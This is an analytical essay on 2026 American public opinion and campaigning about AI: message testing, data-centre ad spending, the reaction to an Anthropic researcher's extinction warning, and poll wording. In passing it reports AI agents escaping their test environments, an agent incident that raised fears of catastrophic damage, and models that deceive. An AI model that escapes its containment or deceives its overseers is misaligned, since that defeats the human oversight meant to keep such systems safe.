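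People can also agree that AI is dangerous without treating it as a priority. At the end of September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered American voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm's definition described only what the AI could do, so many voters apparently inferred the danger themselves. But the firm was polling opinion, not testing messages, and it did so during the wave of warnings. Opposing superintelligence in a survey also takes no effort, and Jain found a few months earlier that most people who think extinction is likely don't rank AI among their top issues.

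To act, people need something to do and a reason to think it will help. People worried about extinction have no obvious first step, and those who expect everyone to die may feel powerless. Messages about job loss have a milder form of the same problem. Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about AI taking their work, but they often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected job loss with politics.

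A planned data centre, by contrast, has an address and a council that can refuse permission. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town with the largest protest by the campaign group PauseAI. The petition collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project, while the protest drew about 300 people in London. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching can take all day. But it shows that it is much easier to organise people around a decision that someone nearby is about to make.

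In the Social Change Lab trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. PsyPost's *How does climate-related anger influence public engagement* similarly reports that among 10,160 Norwegians, anger about climate change, especially at what other people do, was strongly linked to activism but only somewhat to support for climate policies. Anger could help the company-power frame, which gives people someone to be angry with. However, neither finding proves that making people angry makes them act, since committed activists may be angrier to begin with. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports that outrage helped online petitions spread but did not bring them more signatures.

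What people say would move them may also differ from what does, and the Seismic scores are based entirely on self-reports. The British trial improved on this by offering participants a real petition for AI regulation, which over a quarter signed, but signing took only one click and the participants were already taking part in a study. A field experiment avoids this problem. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes one run with the climate group Extinction Rebellion UK, which reached over 350,000 Facebook users and compared how well different advertisements encouraged people to engage with local climate events. None of the AI message tests above was a field experiment.

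Mobilising people about jobs or children might not do much for AI safety, either. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they admit that politicians might settle for age limits on chatbots instead. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but he calls it propaganda to survey the public for whatever message will turn it against AI. Campaigners who believe in several of these dangers can reasonably choose which to mention first, so his criticism is stronger against those who talk about jobs only because warnings about extinction didn't persuade people.

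Finally, message tests give every message the same audience. The newsletter Weekend Reading criticises political pollsters for ignoring how messages spread, and the criticism also applies to tests of AI messages. A warning about jobs may do better in a survey than a warning of extinction, then reach few people because it is no longer news. The extinction warning may have a larger effect if people inside AI companies repeat it and it leads the news for weeks.

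## How did public debate move from jobs and company power to extinction?

Fear of extinction added to the older complaints about AI more than it replaced them. It led the news in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and people who still worked there publicly agreed with his warning, but it had already made headlines in 2023. Candidates kept attacking data centres until the eve of the midterm elections, and many of those who warned of extinction in 2026 blamed the companies for the danger. Nearly all of this history is American.

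### Extinction made headlines in 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, among others. The signatories asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda, automate away all jobs, or come to outnumber and replace humans. They also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". So the first widely read call for a pause already combined concerns about misinformation, unemployment, loss of control and company power.

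No major developer paused. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that dealt only with extinction. It didn't mention jobs or companies or propose any policy, which probably made it easier for the heads of the leading AI companies to sign.

Many commentators were unimpressed. Academics quoted in RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction* wanted the Australian government to regulate AI without dwelling on "speculative doomsday scenarios". A philosopher in Fortune's *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (2023) expected AI to make people question their humanity rather than destroy them. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* asked why people in the industry don't stop if they really think their work could end humanity, a question that came up again in 2026.

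Extinction was a prominent subject in 2023 but never the main one. People were already worrying about jobs, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in the same month as the extinction statement, partly to limit the use of AI in scripts. Existential risks made up only a small part of the press coverage that Allaham and colleagues counted.

### Deepfakes, jobs and power bills

Over the next three years, harms people could see for themselves dominated the debate. In January 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Governments also became less concerned with catastrophic risk. At an international summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

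Data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, then gave people something local to oppose. They use so much electricity that nearby households fear higher bills. Messaging Matters' *Data centers give Democrats an advantage as midterms approach* (2026), a post on a blog about Democratic campaigning, traces the backlash to November 2025, when anger over electricity bills helped a Democrat win a seat on the board that regulates Georgia's utilities. Residents elsewhere complained about water use and about cooling systems that kept them awake. In Utah, opposition to a proposed 40,000-acre campus, larger than Manhattan, led a Republican leader in the state senate to make the developers shrink it. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on new data centres.

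Campaigns responded with more ads about data centres. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) analysed figures from AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, and found only a handful of campaign ads mentioning data centres in January 2026, but 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. The two parties had spent about the same amount on these ads and made much the same argument in them, that data centres get too many tax breaks and push up electricity bills.

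Michael Franz, who helps run a project on political advertising at Wesleyan University, told NPR that the subject suited both parties. He said Democrats could talk about the environment and the cost of living, while Republicans could oppose big corporations and "a system that doesn't care about you". Supporters of the Democrat Sherrod Brown also made the argument about company power in Ohio's Senate race, calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and accusing him of giving corporations over $2.5 billion in tax breaks.

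The companies' wealth made them easier to criticize. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI hoped for a valuation of more than $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Existential risk was still part of the debate, though. In March 2026 some members of Congress wanted to pause data centre construction until Congress had dealt with what Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called "the existential harm AI poses to our society". She may have meant something broader than extinction. Still, some of the politicians who opposed data centres were already giving reasons that went well beyond electricity prices, six months before the warnings that supposedly shifted the debate to extinction.

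AI company staff were also growing more alarmed. In July, more than 1,300 of them signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI (Phillips, 2026, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*). The resignation that made extinction front-page news came five days later.

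### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He warned that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his shares in the company by leaving.

Coxon's post was as much an accusation against the companies as a forecast. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his argument. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but too weak for the pressure they were under. He believed researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be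 making this decision alone.

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan points out that this time senior people still at the company backed Coxon. Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

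By 10 September Coxon's post had 142 million views, according to Axios. Dozens of members of Congress responded, most of them Democrats. The table combines reactions that Axios reported with those in Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026).

| Member of Congress | Response |
|---|---|
| Chris Murphy, Democratic senator | Accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first" |
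| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | Called senators to a briefing and repeated his plan to ban superintelligence |
| Ruben Gallego, Democratic senator | Proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties |
| Ted Lieu, Democratic representative | Renewed his push for a compulsory "kill switch" in AI systems |
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | Called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails |
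| Anna Paulina Luna, Republican representative | Asked for a special session of Congress on AI |
| Nathaniel Moran, Republican representative | Wanted cautious rules that would still let AI "flourish" |
| Mike Johnson, Republican Speaker of the House | Scheduled a vote on data centres but no wider AI bill |

Cruz's reaction was the most surprising, because he had been one of the strongest supporters of beating China in the AI race. Some Democrats were sceptical. One senior member of a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

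Sanders scheduled his briefing for 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage.

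He proposed three steps, and stressed that none of them meant stopping progress altogether:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

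Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had "made little sense back then". Models at the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought the extra time would be useful now because current models behave badly in ways researchers can study.

Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed that AI development should slow down. All four men had signed the letter or the statement in 2023.

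Television took up the story the following week, when ABC and NBC both led their evening news on 14 September with the risks of AI (Bonilla, 2026, *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*). By 19 September President Trump had dismissed fears of extinction as a "hoax", according to Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026).

### Why the warning spread this time

Others had given warnings like Coxon's before. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from losing control of AI, close to Hubinger's figure. Amodei had been giving interviewers similar warnings for years. The July letter had many signatories, while Coxon's post had only one.

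Axios attributes the difference to tone and timing. The agents' escapes were surely part of the timing, since they had given people a real event to point to and had already changed minds in Engagious' focus groups. The public had also spent a year getting angry with AI companies over data centres. A serving safety lead who says his employer has no plan is also harder to dismiss than someone who has left. These explanations could all be true, and the sequence of events doesn't show which mattered most.

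The Axios columnists thought that most people still found AI only modestly useful, "a more clever Google search". If they were right, using AI had given most people little reason to see it as transformative, so their own experience doesn't explain the alarm well. They heard claims about power, danger and recklessness all at once, from people who had seen systems that the public had not. Because those claims came together, the alarm in September is as poor a test as the Harvard talk of whether belief in transformative AI leads to concern.

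### Data centres stayed in the campaign

Axios wrote on 10 September that "until now" much of the backlash had centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. That was a fair description of the past, but the column appeared two days after Coxon's post, too early to tell whether those subjects would fade. The midterm campaign, which ran for another eight weeks, is a better test of whether they did.

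Three later counts can be compared with NPR's. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads in 2026* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the Absecon Group's analysis of digital ads. For *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, searched broadcast and online ads. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) uses AdImpact's figures for the general election.

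| Source | Period | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | January to August | Ads mentioning data centres in races for governor, House and Senate | Over $45 million |
| Greenwood | 2026, to late September | Candidates who ran digital ads about data centres | Over 700 |
| Tech Oversight | 1 July to 30 October | Federal and governors' races with ads about data centres, Big Tech, surveillance or children's safety online | 136 races |
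| Otterbein and Thompson | General election, to late October | Ads about data centres by campaigns and outside groups | $173 million |

Even if the general-election total includes everything that NPR counted, it leaves

173 − 45 = $128 million,

most of which campaigns probably spent in September and October. That would be about $64 million a month, compared with less than $6 million a month from January to August. The comparison is rough because the larger total may cover more kinds of race. Otterbein and Thompson mention over $4 million of ads in a single contest for Pennsylvania's state legislature, a type of race that NPR left out.

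Campaigns also spend most of their money in the last two months, whatever the subject, so the jump doesn't mean that voters cared more about data centres in October than in August. To tell whether they did, we would need to know what share of all advertising dealt with data centres. But the figures do show that campaigns kept running ads on the subject once extinction was in the news. AdImpact found no ad that made an openly positive case for data centres.

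Advertising shifted towards the Democrats during the campaign. Up to August, spending on behalf of the two parties was almost equal, at $22 million for Republicans and $21 million for Democrats. In the general election, Democrats spent $140 million and Republicans $28 million. A Republican primary in Georgia explains part of the shift. More than half of the earlier Republican money went to that state, where attack ads tied one candidate for governor to data centres. By the autumn, Trump was calling opponents of data centres "backwards and poor", which made it awkward for Republican candidates to side with those opponents.

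Most of the ads Tech Oversight collected fit the company-power frame. They linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, such as the companies' donations to Trump's inauguration. Tech Oversight found only two ads by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. In 2026 it found 125 races in which Democrats used the theme and 28 in which Republicans did. Because these add up to 153, both parties must have used it in at least 17 of the 136 races. The group wants Democrats to keep attacking technology companies, so its claim that they had found a winning message needs more evidence than the number of ads.

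None of these counts can show how often candidates warned of extinction. Tech Oversight noticed some ads about AI's dangers, but it would have missed any that used only words like "superintelligence" or "extinction", because its search terms were others, including "data center", "big tech" and "surveillance". None of the four counts covered job losses either. In the argument over data centres, jobs were often a point in AI's favour, because Trump and many other Republicans said the buildings would bring work.

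Candidates' focus on data centres in their ads reflects the powers of the office they seek as well as voters' fears. Governors' races accounted for about $32 million of the $45 million that NPR counted. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told NPR that the federal government has little say over where data centres go, while governors are under heavy pressure to slow them down. A candidate for governor can promise to refuse permits or make developers pay for their own electricity, but can't promise much about superintelligence.

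Something similar happened in Congress. During the week of the warnings, the only AI bill Speaker Johnson had scheduled was the one on data centres, which the House passed the following week. Many Democrats spoke of extinction as something to deal with in 2027, if they won control.

### What counts of news coverage could show

The claim that extinction replaced other subjects is most plausible for television news, because an evening bulletin has only one lead story. But the accounts by Bonilla and Fox News come from conservative critics of the networks, who had a reason to pick out the most alarming broadcasts. Even Bonilla found CBS's coverage more balanced than ABC's and NBC's. Neither account compares how much time the networks gave to extinction and to other subjects.

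Counting September's articles by theme, using the same categories as Allaham and colleagues, would be far more informative, but it would require careful reading. Suppose newspapers usually publish 1,000 articles a month about harms from AI, and 70 of them mention existential risk. In September they publish 3,000, of which 1,000 mention it. The share of articles that don't mention it falls from 93% to 67%, but their number more than doubles, from 930 to 2,000. Readers would see more about jobs and data centres than before. Extinction would have displaced the other themes only if the number of articles about them had fallen.

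A radio programme gives a small example of how extinction can get the headline while present-day problems get more of the time. On 18 September, WNYC's weekly show about the press aired a 50-minute episode called *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. The first segment, about 20 minutes long, dealt with the rival stories people tell about AI's power. The rest was mostly about companies that use Reddit to manipulate chatbots' answers and about how persuasive chatbots are.

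### Critics who joined the two fears

Fear of extinction did not simply replace the earlier fears about jobs and company power, and many of the people warning of extinction kept talking about companies. Coxon complained about what two companies were doing, and Murphy said companies were racing to build a "death machine". Amodei, who runs one of those companies, listed both serious economic disruption and loss of control among AI's risks, and wrote that commercial incentives could make all of the risks worse.

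Some writers on the left made the connection between extinction risk and concerns about jobs and company power their main argument. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why society gives "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published on the day of Coxon's post, counts extreme disruption of the labour market as itself an existential risk. It argues that managing such risks means confronting the AI industry's concentrated power. This use of "existential" covers much more than extinction, but it shows how easily an argument about workers can include the newer fear of extinction.

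Others on the left thought that talk of extinction was a distraction. Phillips describes activists against data centres who believe that talk of runaway AI takes political energy away from water use, surveillance and the treatment of low-paid data workers. Some also regard the warnings as marketing, as Richard Seymour does in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Phillips disagrees. He grants that many earlier predictions of doom came to nothing, but points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf is real. He adds that many of those calling for precautions are academics and officials with nothing to sell.

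Branko Marcetic took a third position in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here*, published on 24 September 2026. He accepts that people should worry about superintelligence but thinks fixation on it hides the damage flawed AI already does. His first example is a CNN report that a chatbot falsely told a military analyst that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. American aircraft had taken off to intercept the ship before officials discovered the mistake. Marcetic also cites military targeting and students who no longer learn to think for themselves.

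The ship example combines concerns from both sides of the debate. Marcetic wanted to turn attention back to present harms, and the harm here is caused by an unreliable product, not a superintelligent one. But Marcetic chose the example because a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear and threaten humanity's survival.

Sanders shows most clearly that a politician need not choose between opposing company power and warning about extinction. By the time the warnings began, he had proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, and he kept pressing for the ban afterwards. In December he declared AI a "national emergency", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He described it as a "product" that experts warn could wipe out humanity, and criticised Congress for letting it be sold without the most basic safeguards.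 Politicians usually talk about dangerous cars or medicines this way, and it makes extinction sound like an extreme case of corporate negligence.

Combining the fears gives people someone to hold responsible for the risk of extinction, which the extinction warnings in the message tests did not do. It also makes public reactions harder to interpret, because a voter who supports Sanders' bill may fear superintelligence, resent the companies, or just want lower electricity bills.

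## Did public concern rise when the debate changed?

Americans were probably more worried about AI in September 2026 than in the spring. Liberals account for most of the increase since 2023. However, worry that AI could end humanity began rising in 2025, when the debate was still mostly about jobs, electricity bills and corporate power. The polls can't show how much the September warnings added, because too much else happened in the same months.

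### The record before September

Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, points out that few pollsters have asked the same question about AI often enough to reveal a trend. Two of the most useful records come from Pew and YouGov. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. YouGov asks how worried people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race", which is much closer to concern about AI safety.

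In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. It hardly changed over the next three years, although AI became far more capable and data centres became a campaign issue. The share was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in 2025, and TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports 52% for June 2026.

Concern may still have deepened without changing people's answers, because those who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 had no stronger answer to choose in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that young adults' concern kept rising. The share of all adults who expected AI to mean fewer jobs also rose, from 64% to 71% in two years. But Pew held these interviews from 22 to 28 June, ten weeks before Jacob Coxon's resignation post, so they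 don't measure opinion in September.

Responses to YouGov's question have fluctuated more. YouGov first asked it in April 2023, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a much lower figure from late 2024. The later figures come from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

| Interviews | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|
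| Early April 2023 | 46% | 19% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | 18% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | – |
| March 2025 | 37% | – |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 16% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | 18% |

Most of these polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points. Two such readings need to differ by about

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall from 46% to 36% passes that test, and so does the recovery to 45%. The difference between June 2025 and April 2026 doesn't. In the spring of 2026, then, Americans were about as worried about extinction as they had been three years earlier.

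The fall in concern fits the idea that concern rises when people talk about extinction and fades when they stop. YouGov's first two polls came within weeks of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and by late 2024 the news was mostly about other harms. The recovery is harder to explain this way, because concern rose by nine points between December 2024 and April 2026, when few politicians were talking about extinction and many were talking about electricity bills.

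People may have noticed how capable AI was becoming and grown more worried about its dangers, as safety campaigners expect. Or they may have been turning against AI in general and become more willing to believe the worst of it. The share who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026. This rise was larger than the rise in fear of extinction, and most of it happened at the same time, so the second explanation is at least as plausible. To test the first, we would need to know whether belief in AI's power rose too. In April 2026, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but one reading can't show whether that share had risen.

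Extinction still worried people less intensely than more familiar harms did. In the April 2026 poll, 18% were very concerned about extinction, compared with 45% about AI replacing human jobs and 46% about technology companies concentrating power. More people, 57%, were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, which is a milder version of losing control.

### What Americans said in September

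The polling firm Public First interviewed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting five days after Coxon's post. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent.

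Landymore's headline goes too far. He gets a majority only by including everyone who chose "moderate", and people who call a risk moderate aren't necessarily terrified of it. Without them, the figure is 37%. That would still be remarkable for a risk of humanity's destruction, but the headline could as easily have said that most Americans did not consider the risk significant.

On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Pessimism outweighed optimism, although people were hopeful about AI's contribution to science. The Economist and YouGov polled Americans from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a similar mix of hope and worry. YouGov also polled people in Britain after a week of warnings and published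 the results as *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

YouGov's two headlines are the most direct evidence that concern was rising at the time. The Politico and CBS results mainly show that it was high, which was already true in July 2023. A poll that month found that 70% of American voters wanted the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority, and 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Because a majority was already concerned three years earlier, the September polls alone don't show that Coxon and Amodei created it.

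### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity, by 45% to 42%. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were worried.

The 19-point rise in concern among liberals is too large to be chance. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be about 8 points. But who identified as liberal changed somewhat between 2023 and 2026, so part of the rise could come from worried people adopting the label.

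It isn't clear whether YouGov interviewed these people before or after 8 September. The comparison was online by 15 September, so the interviews took place either before the warnings or during their first week. The national figures offer a clue about when liberals changed their minds. Suppose liberals make up 30% of adults. A rise of 19 points among them would add

0.30 × 19 ≈ 6 points

to the national figure. But that figure was 45% in early April 2026, one point lower than in 2023. So unless other groups had become less worried by then, much of the rise among liberals must have come between April and September. Conservatives may have dipped and recovered in the meantime, which would allow an earlier start. Even a late rise needn't have been a response to the warnings, because AI companies spent the summer disclosing that their agents had escaped from tests.

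Earlier polls suggest that the political gap is recent. In Clearer Thinking's October 2025 study, political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. In early 2026, YouGov found a moderate gap when it asked, without naming AI, whether "a technology" would end the human race.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern that AI will end humanity | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% | −3 |
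| YouGov, early 2026 | Concern that a technology will end humanity | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | 9 |
| YouGov, by 15 September 2026 | Concern that AI will end humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are "very serious" | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |

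The gaps in the last three rows differ so much that journalists could report either consensus or division in the same month. Landymore saw "only slight variation" between the parties in the Politico poll, and the people who thought destruction almost certain were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters. The Economist/YouGov question wasn't limited to extinction, so a Democrat could call AI's risks very serious while thinking of jobs, surveillance or the companies' closeness to Trump. Ideology also divides people more sharply than party, since both parties include moderates.

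Belief in AI's power does not explain the split between liberals and conservatives. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 66% of Harris voters and 64% of Trump voters thought AI would affect society a lot, but 50% of Harris voters and 41% of Trump voters expected the effects to be negative. This is a problem for the claim that seeing AI as transformative makes people worry, because something else must have driven the two sides apart.

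The partisan gap may partly reflect trust in the people giving the warnings. In Engagious' July focus groups, liberals found AI executives' warnings more convincing than conservatives did. Voters also take cues from their own politicians. Most of the members of Congress who responded to Coxon were Democrats, and by 19 September Trump had called fears of extinction a hoax. The gap was widest in the poll taken around that date, which fits with Republicans following his lead, but the change of question could have produced the same result. Trump's remark can't explain the gap that existed before he made it, though his enthusiasm for the industry might.

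Concern rose among liberals and held steady among conservatives, which also limits how much effect the warnings can have had by mid-September. If YouGov interviewed people after 8 September, conservatives were no more worried than in 2023, despite the most heavily publicised warning about AI in history. If it interviewed them earlier, liberals had become much more worried before that warning was issued.

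### How 53% became 27%

In a YouGov poll for Yahoo in October 2025, 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity. Eight months later, 27% of registered voters in Jain's poll said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The answers to YouGov's question about concern were almost the same in June 2025 and April 2026, and almost every other measure of worry about AI was steady or rising, so the gap between the two polls does not mean that fear had halved.

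The pollsters did interview different groups, but that can't account for the gap either. Suppose registered voters are 70% of adults and 27% of them expect extinction. For the share among all adults to reach 53%, the proportion of unregistered adults who expect it would have to be

(53 − 0.70 × 27) / 0.30 ≈ 114%,

which is impossible. Most of the difference must therefore come from the questions.

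"Destroy" is a looser word than "extinct", so a person who thinks AI will ruin education, art and family life might say it will destroy humanity without expecting anyone to die. The Yahoo figure also includes everyone who chose "somewhat likely". Respondents judged several possible futures one at a time, so they could easily say yes to more than one. Android Central (2025) reports that in the same poll of 1,770 adults, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Since this and the 53% in the Yahoo figure add up to 114%, at least 14% of respondents must have called both futures likely. The two are compatible, because AI could help destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, but it seems more probable that many respondents found each statement plausible when they read it and didn't compare the two.

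YouGov's second poll of April 2023 suggests that people readily call a catastrophe likely. Respondents judged nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. Jain's 27% is only two points above the figure for aliens, although the two come from different polls.

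People's answers to that survey were also inconsistent. Before YouGov mentioned any particular cause, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Then 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war fears extinction, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Naming a cause gives people something to picture, which makes the danger feel more real. People will therefore express more fear in a poll that names AI than in one that asks what they worry about in general.

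The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Two respondents could agree that extinction is very improbable and still give opposite answers. One may say she is concerned because extinction would be so terrible, while the other may say she isn't because she thinks it won't happen.

| Poll | What the pollster counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity | 44% |
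| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Politico, September 2026 | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |

The last two rows differ by 26 points, even though they come from the same people on the same day. The October 2025 and June 2026 results differ by the same amount, so the first four rows are not reliable evidence of a trend, even though plotting them would suggest that fear grew, halved and then more than doubled.

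Small changes to a question often matter less. YouGov's two polls in April 2023 both found 46% concerned, even though the second dropped a passage about "profound risks to society and humanity" and let people say first that extinction by AI was impossible. YouGov also tested three versions of a question about pausing AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the case for a pause and 60% with both sides. The event people have to judge and the answers they can choose from seem to matter most, so polls that differ on either shouldn't be joined into a single trend.

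### Concern about survival, but not about daily life

Quinnipiac University's polling offers a better test of whether September's alarm changed how Americans saw AI, because it repeated a question from March. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But on the repeated question, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March.

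The question about daily life can pick up changes in opinion. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that pessimism on this question rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's trend tables. So pessimism about daily life grew sharply while the public debate was about jobs and data centres, then stopped growing in the half-year when the debate turned to extinction.

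Fear for humanity's survival may have risen in September without affecting what people expected from AI in their own lives, or it may have risen much less than the 73% suggests. That figure is far above the 45% in YouGov's April poll, but "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end of". YouGov also let people say they weren't sure, and 18% did. Leaving them out raises the April figure to 45 / 82 ≈ 55%, and the weaker wording could easily explain much of the remaining gap.

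On either reading, the two worries are partly separate. At least 20% of Americans (73 minus 53) were concerned about human survival without expecting AI to do them more harm than good. A person can reasonably find a chatbot useful every day and still think its successors might get out of control. In Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, Josh Marshall suggests that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are also distinct forms of hostility to AI. Quinnipiac's results fit his view better than the idea that one alarming story makes people more pessimistic about everything AI does. Still, people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others, so the separation is far from complete.

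People's expectations also depend on which uses of AI they have in mind. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) reports that 45% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 35% thought it would make life worse. Of the same respondents, 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes. Many must have held both views, which again suggests that people can worry about accidents while hoping for ordinary benefits.

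When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, the scenario at the centre of the September debate. The 73% therefore probably includes many who fear a dictator or terrorist using powerful AI. They count as having a safety concern because they are worried about severe harm, but they may not share Coxon's fear that nobody will be able to control the machines.

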